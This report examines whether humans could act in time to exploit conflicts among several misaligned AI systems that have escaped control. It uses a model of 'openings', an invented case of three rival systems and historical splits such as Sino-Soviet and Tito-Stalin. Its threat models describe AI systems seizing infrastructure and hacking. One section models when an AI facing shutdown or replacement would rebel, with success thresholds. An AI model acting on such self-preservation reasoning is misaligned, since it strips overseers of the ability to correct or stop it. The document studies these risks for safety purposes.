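# Could humans act in time on conflicts among rival AI systems?

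## Background: rivalry among AI systems and the time humans need to respond

AI risk researchers use the term "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain it. Much of the older writing on the subject imagined a single system that outgrows every competitor. Several powerful systems might instead escape human control at about the same time and then compete with one another. Some writers expect this competition to leave humans in a better position than they would be in under a single dominant system, because rivals obstruct each other and may want human help. Whether people could use that advantage depends partly on how much time they have, since a conflict between AI systems might begin and end before any government understood it.

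A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a mild example, in which an early version of a leading chatbot produced a message threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin a user. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on what happens when AI companies hand their own research over to AI agents, reports more serious recent cases, in which misaligned agents tried to hack government websites and outside companies. The larger risk it describes is a cycle in which misaligned agents build successors that are also misaligned, and more capable each time. If this happened at several companies in the same year, it could produce several powerful misaligned systems.

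A world is multipolar when several AI systems or groups of them hold power and none dominates. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios*, a reference page on a forum that hosts much of this debate, refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the idea. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, also uses the word for a world in which governments, companies and other human institutions share power. Humans start from a much worse position when the AI systems themselves hold power, as in the scenarios considered here.

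In an invented case, three misaligned AI systems, A, B and C, hold most of the power that governments and large companies once held. A is the strongest and runs about half of the world's large data centres. B runs most of heavy industry, including the chip plants, and C runs the remaining data centres. People still staff many of the power stations and repair the cables. For two years A has supplied B with computing capacity in exchange for chips. Then they fall out over the output of a new plant. B stops its deliveries, A tries to seize the plant's control systems, and B wrecks the cooling at four of A's sites. A loses a fifth of its computing capacity, while C has not yet acted.

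### Why rivalry might leave humans more room

Beren Millidge argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) that if one all-powerful AI rules, alignment has to succeed at the first attempt. If there are many AIs of roughly equal strength, people can learn from a failure in the first system and try again with the second and third, and the other AIs would resist a rogue one, provided that attack is not much easier than defence. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026), by Trivedi, Jaques, Cross and colleagues, similarly describes a lone system as a single point of failure, because nothing else exists to check it if its alignment is subtly wrong. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025), published by the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised AI, adds that one dominant organisation would probably search less hard for deception by its AI systems than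 a population of rivals would.

Most of this work assumes that some of the systems are aligned or that humans can still build new ones. Neither assumption holds for A, B and C. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) comes closer to their case because the systems in its model give human welfare no weight.

The model starts with one superintelligence that wants something humans own, such as zinc, and can either buy it or steal it. The system's payoff is S from unpunished theft, E from trade and −P from punished theft, with S > E > −P. Humans lose C if they punish theft and H if they tolerate it. If C is smaller than H, humans will punish. The system can foresee this, so it trades, because E is better than −P. Thompson then removes the power to punish and adds rival systems. Humans can now take their output to a competitor, so each system restrains itself because taking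 too much today would leave it less to take tomorrow. By Thompson's account, the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish, they cannot leave, and the system does not care about its future income.

That is a real argument for rivalry, and it does not depend on anyone's goodwill. But the basic game assumes that humans always get a turn after the system moves, however long they take. The threat to leave has a similar weakness, since it works only if a rival still exists, and is still a rival, when people are organised enough to leave.

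People who favour a multipolar world accept that it has dangers. Millidge thinks competition could erode even good alignment, because systems that spend effort on humans lose ground to systems that do not. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists repeated takeover attempts and much wider access to biological and cyber weapons among the dangers. The claim at issue is therefore that competing misaligned systems leave humans more room to recover than one misaligned system that rules alone.

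### Two doubts

A and B might never let the quarrel get so far. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai argued that AI systems will probably coordinate far more easily than humans can, for example by combining their goals and merging into a single agent. If A and B merged, there would be no rivalry left to exploit.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a 2023 essay, reaches the same conclusion without any merging. It notes that powers that hate each other often ally against someone weaker, as rival colonial empires did, and attributes this to communication. In its main example, a clever member of a pre-industrial tribe tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. The plan is sensible, but the two nations meet each other many times between their audiences with him. They use his offer as a bargaining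 chip in their own disputes, work out what each other knows, and eventually agree on terms better than any the tribe could have offered.

A reader's comment on the essay objects that misaligned systems are also misaligned with each other, and that partly aligned systems could form a coalition around human interests. Such a coalition is possible only if some systems are partly aligned. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) uses cats to illustrate what a weaker party might get. Cats have done fairly well by training humans to feed them and often to provide medical care, but they have no say in whether humans spay them.

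The tribe in the story loses largely because its rivals negotiate faster, so the first doubt is already partly about speed. If A and B can reach an agreement in a minute, humans have only that minute to act.

The second doubt is about speed. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, 2024) compares the problem to a car's stopping distance: perfect brakes are no use to a driver who has no time to react. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response that is better than random. If events move too fast for that, human choices stop mattering. One of the objections the page lists, which bears directly on A, B and C, is that AI may speed up the detection of dangers, and the response to them, as much as it speeds up the dangers. If humans control none of the strongest systems, though, that help would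 have to come from an AI adviser (an AI system that humans rely on to monitor and interpret events and recommend action), and people would have to decide how far to trust it.

Machine speed is a pace of action too fast for a person to step in before the next move. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told 80,000 Hours in an interview that commanders in such a war might be like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general instructions but unable to intervene in the play. He worries that there is no good way to call a timeout in war.

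The two doubts are easier to separate than they first appear. Bales lists a multipolar world and a pace of change that humans can follow as separate assumptions, and contrasts the second with radical change over weeks, days or even hours. A world could easily satisfy the first and fail the second. Researchers can already investigate the second by measuring how quickly disputes between automated systems unfold and how long governments take to act, whereas nobody can yet observe whether systems like A and B would come into conflict. The question from here on is therefore whether humans could act in time if powerful AI systems do sometimes come into conflict.

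### Openings, windows and the four steps of a response

An opening is a situation, created by rivalry among AI systems, in which humans could act to improve their position. Its window is how long it lasts. Response time is how long humans need to notice an opening, understand it, decide what to do and do it. An opening is usable if its window is longer than the response time. By comparing the two, one can calculate how many openings remain usable as AI systems get faster.

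The four steps are easy to confuse, but they fail for different reasons. In the invented case, the cooling fails at A's four sites shortly after two on a Tuesday morning. An engineer at the regional grid sees the fall in electricity demand within seconds. That is not enough to recognise an opening, because data centres also shut down for maintenance, and A has good reason to make the loss look routine while C is watching too. The split between A and B began perhaps a week earlier, when the chip deliveries stopped, and no human saw it.

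Understanding what happened takes longer, because people have to work out that B did the damage, that A cannot repair it quickly, and that the conflict is not a trick to make human opponents reveal themselves. Much of the evidence is on machines that A and B control.

Suppose that by Thursday a few officials in three countries are convinced that A is weak. One wants to cut the power to A's remaining sites, another would rather sell A the power in return for concessions, and the third thinks either plan would let B take over the world. They also need each other's cooperation, because A can move its work from a country that cuts the power to one that doesn't. They agree late on Friday. Crews drive overnight and reach the substations on Saturday morning.

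A has been renting capacity from C since Friday afternoon. The window for exploiting A's weakness lasted about three and a half days, and the response took a little over four. None of the steps looks unreasonably slow, and an hour saved on any of them would have helped equally, so faster crews could have made up for slow ministers. Some of the work could also have overlapped, with the crews on the road while the officials argued. But a plan to use the window can also shorten it. If A had learned on Thursday what the officials were discussing, it might have gone to C a day sooner, much as the two colonial powers in the story turned the tribe's offer to their own use.

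The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control would emerge gradually in most cases and that early detection would allow timely intervention. A gradual loss would give people time to set up monitoring and agree on who may decide what before these are needed, but it would not slow later conflicts between the AI systems.

### Three kinds of opening

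*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition of loss of control from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers cases where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The paper treats the difference between the two as the critical distinction. If regaining control is impossible, humans have no opening to exploit, and more time doesn't help. If it is only "extremely costly", an opening is a moment when it becomes less so. The case of A, B and C contains three such moments, and humans could use each one differently.

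The first opening is a split between allies. When B stops its deliveries, A needs another source of chips and B needs computing capacity. Whatever people still own or make becomes more valuable to both, and people can offer it to one of them or withhold it from both. Thompson's argument about competition applies most directly here. This opening is also the least risky for the people involved, and probably the hardest to see from outside.

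Open conflict is easier to see. Once two rival AI systems are attacking each other's machines, humans can side with one of them, and their help matters most when the two are nearly equal in strength. Taking sides is dangerous, because the fighting may wreck power grids and ports that people also depend on, and the winning system will no longer need the humans who helped it.

With a fifth of its capacity gone, A, the leading system, may be unable to defend everything it holds, and people may be able to regain control of infrastructure such as power stations, cables and data centres. In Thompson's model, punishment then becomes possible again. Thompson's examples of sanctions include limiting electricity and computing power and cutting off internet access, all of which require a system too weak to prevent them. But C can see the same weakness and can decide how to respond before Friday.

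### Why the evidence is indirect

No group of misaligned AI systems has held power and then come into conflict, so nobody can measure how much time humans would have to act. There is evidence on parts of the problem, including how long opportunities to intervene last and how fast people respond.

Theory comes first because it shows how the number of usable openings changes as one side speeds up. Diplomatic history shows how long others had to take advantage of splits between rival powers when both sides moved at a human pace. Crisis records show how quickly governments and international bodies respond, and nuclear alarms show what happens to human judgment when people have only minutes to decide. Automated markets, AI agents and automated weapons already produce events at machine speed, though these systems have human owners and are not competing to rule anyone. War games and negotiation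 games put human and AI players into invented crises, while experiments test how well people supervise automated systems and weigh advice from them. Forecasts and industrial data are evidence on whether the need for chips, electricity and construction would slow AI rivals down. The last topic is rules that people agree on in advance, such as automatic halts, standing orders and enforced delays, which could help people respond faster or give them more time.

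## Theory: how speed changes the number of usable openings

Faster AI systems would probably come into conflict with each other more often, which would give humans more openings, but each opening would close sooner. A simple model, created for this report with invented inputs, illustrates how the two effects combine.

### A model of usable openings

Suppose openings appear n times a year on average, and each has the same chance of closing on any day, however long it has lasted. The lengths of the openings then follow an exponential distribution. If their mean length is w, the share that last longer than the response time R is e^(−R/w), so humans have an average of n × e^(−R/w) usable openings a year. With two openings a year, a mean length of 60 days and a response time of 10 days, humans have about 1.7 usable openings a year.

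Now let the rivalry run k times faster while humans stay as slow as before. Openings appear k × n times a year and the mean window shrinks to w/k, so the number of usable openings a year becomes

k × n × e^(−kR/w).

While k is small, the number of usable openings rises with k because the extra openings more than make up for the shorter windows. The number peaks at k = w/R, where the average window is as long as the response time. Beyond that point it falls, because the exponential decline outweighs the growth in openings.

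| k | Openings a year | Mean window | Share longer than 10 days | Usable openings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 60 days | 85% | 1.7 |
| 6 | 12 | 10 days | 37% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 40 | 3 days | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| 60 | 120 | 1 day | 0.005% | 0.005 |

At k = 60, a new opening appears every three days, but humans would wait about 180 years on average for one they could use.

A faster human response helps much more at the fast end of the table than at the slow end. Halving the response time to five days adds about 9% to the number of usable openings at k = 1. At k = 60 it raises the number from 0.005 to 0.8, roughly 150 times as many. A government that judged faster response by its results in a slow world would probably decide that it wasn't worth the money.

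The rise in the middle of the table depends on two assumptions. One is that conflicts become more frequent at the same rate as they become shorter. If AI systems still came into conflict only twice a year, perhaps over new chip plants that take as long to build as before, the number of usable openings would fall from the start, to 0.7 at k = 6.

The other assumption is that the rivalry goes on indefinitely. If one system instead wins for good after 20 openings, extra speed never gives humans more usable openings per contest. At k = 1 they get about 17 over ten years, and at k = 6 they get about 7 in twenty months. At k = 60 the contest lasts two months and they almost certainly get none.

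### Long windows, hidden quarrels and a single success

Data on real conflicts suggest that an exponential distribution makes very long windows too rare. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives figures for 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about fifteen months on average. Thirteen lasted at least three years, and six of those lasted at least five. An exponential distribution with the same mean would predict about seven wars of at least three years and one or two of at least five. Wars are not openings, and AI systems are not states, but the comparison shows how much a few unusually long cases can matter.

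If one opening in twenty in the worked example had a mean window of 600 days instead of 60, then at k = 60 humans would have about 2.2 usable openings a year instead of 0.005. Nearly all of them would come from the long-lived group, so humans would do better to work out early which disputes will last than to respond to every new one. This helps only up to a point, because at k = 600 even the long windows would average one day.

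Rivals may also hide their conflicts. The political scientist James Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that even rational states conceal their strength or resolve because disclosure can leave them vulnerable or spoil a first strike. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate because the Russians would have had no reason to believe an announcement, and a convincing explanation would have revealed its plan of attack. A would hide its cooling failures from C for much the same reason, and so would hide them from people too.

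If concealment delays humans by ten days, the response time in the example doubles to 20 days. The number of usable openings then falls slightly at k = 1, from 1.7 to 1.4, and much more at k = 6, from 4.4 to 1.6.

Humans may need only one success. If openings appear independently, and U is the number of usable openings a year, the chance of getting at least one within T years is 1 − e^(−UT). That chance is about 99% in a single year at k = 6, and about 5% in ten years at k = 60. But people can have enough time and still fail. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the chance of a success at k = 6 is 36% within a year and 89% within five. These figures assume that failed attempts do no harm, which is optimistic, since a failed attempt would show the rivals what humans can do and how they do it.

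### How fast would the rivalry be?

Nobody has measured k. Most figures people quote in this debate are hardware comparisons or guesses, and they don't separate how quickly a system reacts, how quickly it finishes a long task, and how many copies of it can work at once.

The best-known argument about reaction speed comes from Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* describes how he shows people slow-motion footage of a crowd that barely moves, then asks them to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions and acting 10 million times faster than humans, for what would feel to the systems like 10 million years. To such systems, humans would look like plants or rocks. The ratio comes from comparing the speeds of transistors and brain cells, and one reader reconstructs it as a billion cycles a second divided by about a hundred.

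Nick Bostrom uses "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. In a passage from *Superintelligence*, quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), a mind running at 10,000 times human speed watches a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours. A one-metre fall takes just under half a second, so a little over an hour is more accurate. At a million times human speed, the mind could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

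On this view, the ten-day response time in the example is far too slow. Ten days would be equivalent to nearly three years for a system running 100 times faster than a person, and to about 270,000 years at Critch's ratio.

Several of Critch's readers think the ratio is far too high. One points out that running a whole mind 10 million times faster would produce heat that has to be removed, although a small, fast program could still handle the most urgent reactions. Another finds a factor of 100 plausible and thinks the argument still holds at that speed. A fast reaction is also only one part of a long task, such as repairing a damaged site or designing a weapon, where later steps have to wait for earlier ones. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) includes an invented scenario for 2028 in which each AI agent is about ten times as productive as the engineer it replaced,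 but some of that gain could come from working nonstop rather than working faster.

Extra copies affect the model differently. A thousand copies can hold a thousand conversations at once, as another of Critch's readers notes, but the moves within a single dispute still have to happen in order. If copies mainly let AI systems run more disputes in parallel, they raise n and leave w unchanged, which is good for humans. They would shorten windows only where people or machines can divide the work of closing an opening, as with many repairs.

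These differences matter less than one might expect, because the slowest steps set the pace. Let f be the share of a window that goes on steps no AI can hurry, such as moving heavy equipment. If everything else runs s times faster, the rivalry as a whole speeds up by

k = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s).

With f at 10%, k is about 9 if the systems think 100 times faster than people and 10 if they think 10 million times faster. In the worked example, both values are close to the peak and give humans nearly four usable openings a year. With f at 1%, k is already 50 when the systems think 100 times faster, and humans get one usable opening in about forty years. The size of f, which depends on how much of the rivalry takes place in the physical world, therefore matters more than the speed ratio Critch and his critics disagree about. Competition would probably reduce f over time. One reply to Critch's post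 argues that AI systems that can work around slow humans will have an advantage over those that cannot.

### Could equally fast rivals reach a deadlock?

The slow-motion argument compares AI systems with humans, but when A is weak, the length of the window depends largely on what B and C do. If A can think for the equivalent of centuries about how to recover, B can think for just as long about how to stop it. The length of a contest is the number of moves multiplied by the time per move, and speed reduces only the time per move.

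A conflict between evenly matched sides may take a very large number of moves to finish. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, model the struggle between people who want to restrict AI and people who want it to replace human workers as a chain of battles. Each victory moves the front one step, and the war ends when one side has no ground left. The same mathematics can describe a war between A and B. If each side starts with 100 steps to lose and has even odds in every battle, the standard formula gives an average of 10,000 battles. If one side has a 60% chance of winning each battle, the average drops to about 500.

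If each battle takes an hour, the even contest lasts almost fourteen months and the lopsided one three weeks. A government with a ten-day response time could probably act in time in either. If each battle takes a minute, the even contest lasts a week and the lopsided one about eight hours, and the government would usually be too late in both. Deadlock can therefore offset a good deal of speed, though not an unlimited amount, and it does so in the cases where human help would matter most.

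A and B could also end the contest early by making peace. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) treats war as a sequence of battles with recurring chances to negotiate. If A and B had a 1% chance of settling after each battle, the even contest would last about 100 battles instead of 10,000. It would then take about four days if each battle lasted an hour.

Whether rival AI systems settle depends on why they are fighting. Some wars start because each side misjudges the other, and fighting corrects the mistake. Powell cites Fearon's finding that after a few years both sides in a civil war usually understand each other's abilities and resolve. AI systems might learn as much in an afternoon. Other wars continue because neither side can trust the other to keep an agreement, and better information doesn't solve that problem. A long deadlock between fast systems is more plausible in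 the second kind of war, unless they can bind themselves to agreements, as Wei Dai expects.

### Why a fading advantage leads to early action

Political scientists also speak of windows, but they mean periods in which a state has an advantage it expects to lose. Stephen Van Evera's lecture notes, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, include the hypothesis that larger fluctuations in relative power raise the risk of war. One of his examples is Germany in 1914, which was stronger than Russia but expected Russia to catch up.

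War destroys things that both sides want, so a deal should leave both better off. Fearon argues that the stronger side may still fight because the rising side cannot make a believable promise. Suppose that B is stronger than A today, but A will be stronger once its new chip plant opens. A could offer B a permanent share of the output, but nobody could make A keep its word after the plant opened. B knows this and attacks while it can still win. In Fearon's account, B attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect A to attack.

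Powell shows when this happens. Let d be the share of the prize that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the change in the rising side's chance of winning between one round of bargaining and the next. If both sides are patient, they fight when

Δ × (1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of everything, the chance of winning has to shift by more than 25 percentage points in a single round.

The shift in power is measured per round of bargaining, so extra speed does not by itself make fighting more likely. AI systems that grow ten times faster and also negotiate ten times as often face the same shift per round as before. A sudden jump in power could push them into war, for example from a new generation of models or control of the only plant that makes a vital part. Jack Levy similarly finds that, among states, a limited shift in power is most likely to provoke an attack if it crosses an important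 military threshold. His examples include Israel's strikes on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007.

Outsiders can sometimes predict such a threshold, since a chip plant takes time to build. They could prepare for the weeks before the plant opens without knowing whether A and B have quarrelled. The attack itself would probably still surprise them, because a side that plans to strike first has a strong reason to hide its plans. Van Evera argues that where conquest is easy, states are more secretive and more often present their rivals with a fait accompli, and shifts in power create larger windows.

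The theory applies to humans as well. In the invented case, people still staff many of the power stations, and each one that A automates reduces their bargaining power. As a declining power, they have the usual reason to act before their position gets worse. They should also be suspicious of that reasoning. Van Evera argues in *Causes of War* that most of the conditions that make an early attack worthwhile are rare today, but that policymakers often think they exist, and that this mistake caused many modern wars. Officials who have waited years for an opening may be especially prone to it.

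### Would an AI that fears its successor rebel early?

An AI system can lose its advantage by being replaced. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) models a system that earns a reward r at every step and has a probability p of being shut down by humans before the next step. The system discounts future rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, per step. If it cooperates, it can expect a total discounted reward of r / (1 − γ(1 − p)). If it seizes control at once, losing C in the process, it can expect γr / (1 − γ) − C.

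With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, cooperation is worth about 50r and rebellion is worth 99r minus the cost. The system therefore rebels if the cost is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. If it rebels, it does so immediately, because nothing in the model changes with time and waiting only risks shutdown.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to shutdown and rebellion had no other downside, the same system would need at least a 51% chance of success to rebel. If the risk of shutdown rose to 5% per step, that minimum would fall to 17%, and at a 10% risk it would fall to 9%. For a system that cares about its own goals, replacement by a successor with different goals is about as bad as shutdown, so the sooner it expects a successor, the lower the chance of success it should accept.

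The model leaves out that an AI system's chances of success may also improve if it waits. *Can the AI afford to wait*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares that improvement with the risk that further training changes the system's goals or that its developer abandons it for a newer model. As a rough rule, waiting is worthwhile only while the monthly percentage growth in the chance of success exceeds the monthly risk of losing the opportunity. A system whose chances improve by 5% a month but which has a 10% monthly risk of being replaced would do better to act now. The essay concludes that the first serious takeover attempt might come from a less capable system than people expect.

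That would be fairly good news for humans, because a weaker system is easier to stop and conflicts would begin while k was still small. But a system with poor odds has choices other than rebellion. A comment on the essay argues that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would consider peaceful strategies first, including openly admitting that its values differ from other people's. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* describes a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs, played by people, refused to build more capable systems because they did not expect to be able to control them.

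Redwood Research proposes that humans offer such a system a deal. The system would reveal its misalignment and stop sabotaging safety research, and in return a foundation would hold money to spend on its interests. The main obstacle is the one Fearon identified between states, because the AI has little reason to believe that people will pay once they no longer need its help. In the invented scenario, the successor arrives nine months after the weaker system, so the company has that long to make a credible offer. This window is far longer than any in the table because humans still decide when the next model comes out, and they lose that control to A once it designs its own replacements.

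## Historical cases: how long splits between rival powers could be exploited

Splits between states, and between factions within them, have been exploitable for anywhere from a day to about thirty years. In each of the eight cases below, a third party stood to gain. The opportunity ended when the two sides made peace, when one of them won, or when the third party had nothing more to gain. Several of the dates are debatable, especially where both sides hid the early stages of a quarrel.

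| Split | Third party | Began | Third party noticed | Third party acted | Closed | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and the Soviet Union | United States | Late 1950s | Early 1960s | July 1971 to February 1972 | May 1989 | About 30 years |
| Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union | United States | June 1948 | Within days | September 1949 | June 1955 | 7 years |
| Germany and the Western powers | Soviet Union | March 1939 | April 1939 | 23 August 1939 | 22 June 1941 | 27 months |
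| Bulgaria and its Balkan allies | Ottoman Empire | 1 June 1913 | By 30 June | July 1913 | 10 August 1913 | 10 weeks |
| Italy and Germany | Britain and the United States | 25 July 1943 | Same day | 3 September 1943 | 8 September 1943 | 45 days |
| Soviet coup plotters and reformers | Estonia | 18 August 1991 | 19 August | 20 August | 21 August | 3 days |
| The Wagner company and the Russian army | Ukraine and Western governments | 23 June 2023 | Same day or earlier | No major action | 24 June 2023 | About a day |
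| Tlaxcala and the Aztec Empire | Hernán Cortés | Decades before 1519 | Summer 1519 | September 1519 | August 1521 | Decades, of which Cortés had 28 months |

The time between noticing a split and acting on it ranges from less than two days to nine years, and it is mostly shorter where the window was shorter. Governments may hurry when they have to, but the pattern may also reflect which cases get recorded, since a government that needs a year to respond to a three-day split leaves historians no event to write about. In 1938, German officers planned to arrest Hitler if he ordered an attack on Czechoslovakia, and opponents of his regime sent a messenger to London to ask for a firm British stand. The Munich agreement averted the attack, and the plan was not carried out. Historians know about it largely because a few participants survived the war and described it. Most missed openings probably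 leave less evidence, so the table makes success look more common than it was.

### Splits that lasted for years

*“Playing a Game,” Finding a “Lever”*, a book chapter on the diplomacy of Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger, dates the first visible signs of the Sino-Soviet conflict to the late 1950s. American analysts noticed them. A diplomat who worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau recalls in HuffPost's *Two Shades of Red* that the evidence became steadily clearer after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, although much of it was in obscure publications. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was interested but sceptical, as were many others, who thought the two communist powers might be staging the quarrel as a deception. By the diplomat's account, another ten years passed before Nixon acted on the split.

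The quarrel between China and the Soviet Union was hard to dismiss as a hoax because both sides lost soldiers in it. In March 1969, their troops fought twice over an island in the Ussuri River. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records, describes how Nixon and Kissinger then tried to open secret channels to Beijing through Pakistan and Romania. Officials who suspected that A and B were staging their quarrel could likewise look at what each had lost. Two AI systems could easily fake angry messages, but they would have to sacrifice much more to stage a quarrel that wrecked the cooling at four data centres.

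Kissinger flew to Beijing in July 1971 and Nixon followed in February 1972, almost three years after the first border clash. According to 20th Century Wars' *February 21, 1972*, Kissinger offered to support China's entry to the United Nations, to keep Beijing informed about American dealings with Moscow, and to withdraw gradually from Vietnam. The delay did the United States little harm, because the split was still deepening and would last another seventeen years.

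Yugoslavia's break with Stalin was much easier to recognise. The Cominform, the Soviet-led organisation of communist parties, expelled the Yugoslav party on 28 June 1948. E-International Relations' *Why Was Yugoslavia Expelled from Cominform?* notes that by 1 July *The Times* was already suggesting that disputes over foreign affairs had caused the expulsion. Even so, the first American loan did not come until September 1949. Military aid took longer, and *United States gives military and economic aid to communist Yugoslavia* (2009) describes President Truman's request to Congress for it as part of a policy to widen the split between Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union.

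New World Encyclopedia's *Tito-Stalin split* describes how Yugoslavia, the weaker side, turned to the United States for help because it had lost its main trading partners, feared invasion and faced thousands of border incidents. An AI system that is losing a fight might likewise contact humans before they have noticed it. Humans would then not need to detect the fight themselves, which is one of the four steps of a response, but they would still have to decide whether to believe the system.

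### Splits that lasted for weeks or months

Germany's occupation of Prague in March 1939 ended most British hopes of a settlement with Hitler, and both sides soon wanted the Soviet Union as an ally, or at least neutral. On 17 April, Moscow proposed an alliance to Britain and France. The talks continued into the summer. A British and French military mission travelled by slow ship, reached Moscow on 11 August, and could not promise that Poland would let Soviet troops cross its territory. On 20 August, Hitler sent Stalin a telegram asking him to receive the German foreign minister. Three days later, the two governments signed a pact that secretly divided much of eastern Europe between them.

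A faster ship would probably not have saved the British and French offer, since Hitler was willing to give away other countries' land and Britain and France were not. But the episode shows how quickly a government can act once one person can decide. Germany and the Soviet Union completed their final exchange in three days, after sounding each other out over the summer.

Stalin benefited from the split for almost two years. He annexed eastern Poland, the Baltic states and part of Romania while Germany and the Western powers fought each other, and he sold Germany grain and oil. Then France fell in six weeks, much sooner than he had expected. Germany no longer faced a major enemy on land in the west, and in June 1941 it invaded the Soviet Union. Stalin had received many warnings, including one from Churchill, but suspected they were an attempt to draw him into the war. People who sold electricity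 to A would run the same risk, because their help might let A win before they had finished exploiting the split.

The Balkan League is a more encouraging precedent. In 1912, Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro drove the Ottoman Empire out of nearly all its European territory, then quarrelled over Macedonia. Serbia and Greece secretly allied against Bulgaria on 1 June 1913. Bulgaria attacked both at the end of the month, and Romania then joined the war against Bulgaria. A little over three weeks after the fighting began, the Ottoman army retook Edirne, which the empire had surrendered that spring. The Ottomans kept the city, even though they had just lost a war to the whole League.

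They could act quickly because they still had an army within marching distance. Britain and the United States had far more power in 1943 but made less use of their opportunity. The king of Italy dismissed Mussolini on 25 July, and the new government publicly promised to keep fighting beside Germany while it looked for a way out of the war. Its envoy to the Allies did not reach Madrid until 15 August. Britain and the United States then had to agree on terms with each other as well as with the Italians. The two sides signed an armistice on 3 September and announced it on the 8th, just before the main Allied landing.

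Germany had used the time better. Its planners had been preparing for an Italian defection since the spring, and German troops began crossing the Alps in large numbers within days of Mussolini's fall. When the armistice was announced, a codeword set the plan in motion. German forces disarmed most of the Italian army and took Rome within two days. The Allies gained most of the Italian fleet and a foothold in the south, but the fighting in Italy went on until May 1945. The Allies nominally had six weeks to exploit the split, but they had lost much of the opportunity before the armistice became public. In the invented case, C could do the same to humans by preparing for the break between A and B before it happened.

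### Splits that lasted for days

On 18 August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev, and the next morning they announced that they had taken power. Estonia, a Soviet-ruled country of about 1.5 million people, already had an elected parliament that wanted independence. Late on 20 August, as Soviet troops headed for Tallinn, the parliament voted to restore the country's independence. The coup collapsed the next day, and Moscow recognised Estonian independence on 6 September.

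About forty hours passed between the plotters' announcement and the vote. Estonians had argued about independence for years, so they did not have to choose a goal, and the body with the authority to act could meet in one building. The vote was also a gamble, because the plotters would probably have reversed it by force if they had held on to power.

The Wagner mutiny ended even sooner. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, turned against Russia's military leaders on the evening of 23 June 2023. His men seized a headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, but by the following evening he had accepted a deal and turned back. American intelligence had known for days that he was preparing something. Western governments stayed out and told Moscow so, partly because they did not want to unsettle a state with thousands of nuclear warheads or give Vladimir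 Putin an excuse to blame them. Ukraine kept attacking at the front but made no breakthrough.

Faster detection would hardly have helped, because it was far from clear that a Prigozhin victory would have been good for anyone else, and nobody could settle that question in a day. Governments that had to choose between A and B on similarly short notice would face the same difficulty, and they would know less about either system than they did about the two sides in Russia.

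### Cortés and the Tlaxcalans

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Towns that resented paying tribute to the Aztecs soon told him how many enemies the empire had. In September he fought the Tlaxcalans, who had resisted the empire for decades, and then made an alliance with them. When the Aztecs drove him out of their capital in 1520, Tlaxcala took in the survivors. When he besieged the capital in 1521, tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies fought beside about 900 Spaniards. Spain ended up ruling both the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans.

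Cortés relied on a split to beat a much stronger power with a small force, but he also had steel weapons, horses and ships that brought reinforcements, and smallpox killed a large share of his opponents. These advantages let him dominate his allies once the war was over. Humans facing A and B would have nothing comparable, except perhaps their remaining control over power stations and cables.

The Tlaxcalans are the closer match. They had soldiers, food and a safe place to retreat to, all of which the Spanish needed until they won. Their decision to help was reasonable, since the Aztec empire had surrounded them, and they came out of the war better than the Aztecs did, with their own local government and some privileges. But they then spent decades petitioning the Spanish crown to respect those privileges, because they had lost the power to enforce them. If people help one AI system defeat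 another, they would need to get whatever they want in return before the victory.

Most of the powers in the table that successfully exploited a split were strong themselves. The Ottomans and the Estonians are the closest examples of a weak bystander. Each took back one valuable thing while stronger opponents were busy, and neither tried to decide who won.

### When attempts to divide an alliance succeed

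Political scientists call an attempt to split opponents, or to keep them from joining forces, a wedge strategy. Timothy Crawford's *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (2011) argues that the wedge strategies most likely to matter rely on concessions, compensation and other inducements. Its two cases are Germany's approach to the Soviet Union in 1939 and Britain's attempts to win over Italy in the late 1930s. Britain's attempts failed, and Italy entered the war on Germany's side in June 1940. Crawford's longer study of diplomacy around the two world wars, *The Power to Divide* (2022), adds that the offer has to be credible and that the divider's own allies can obstruct it.

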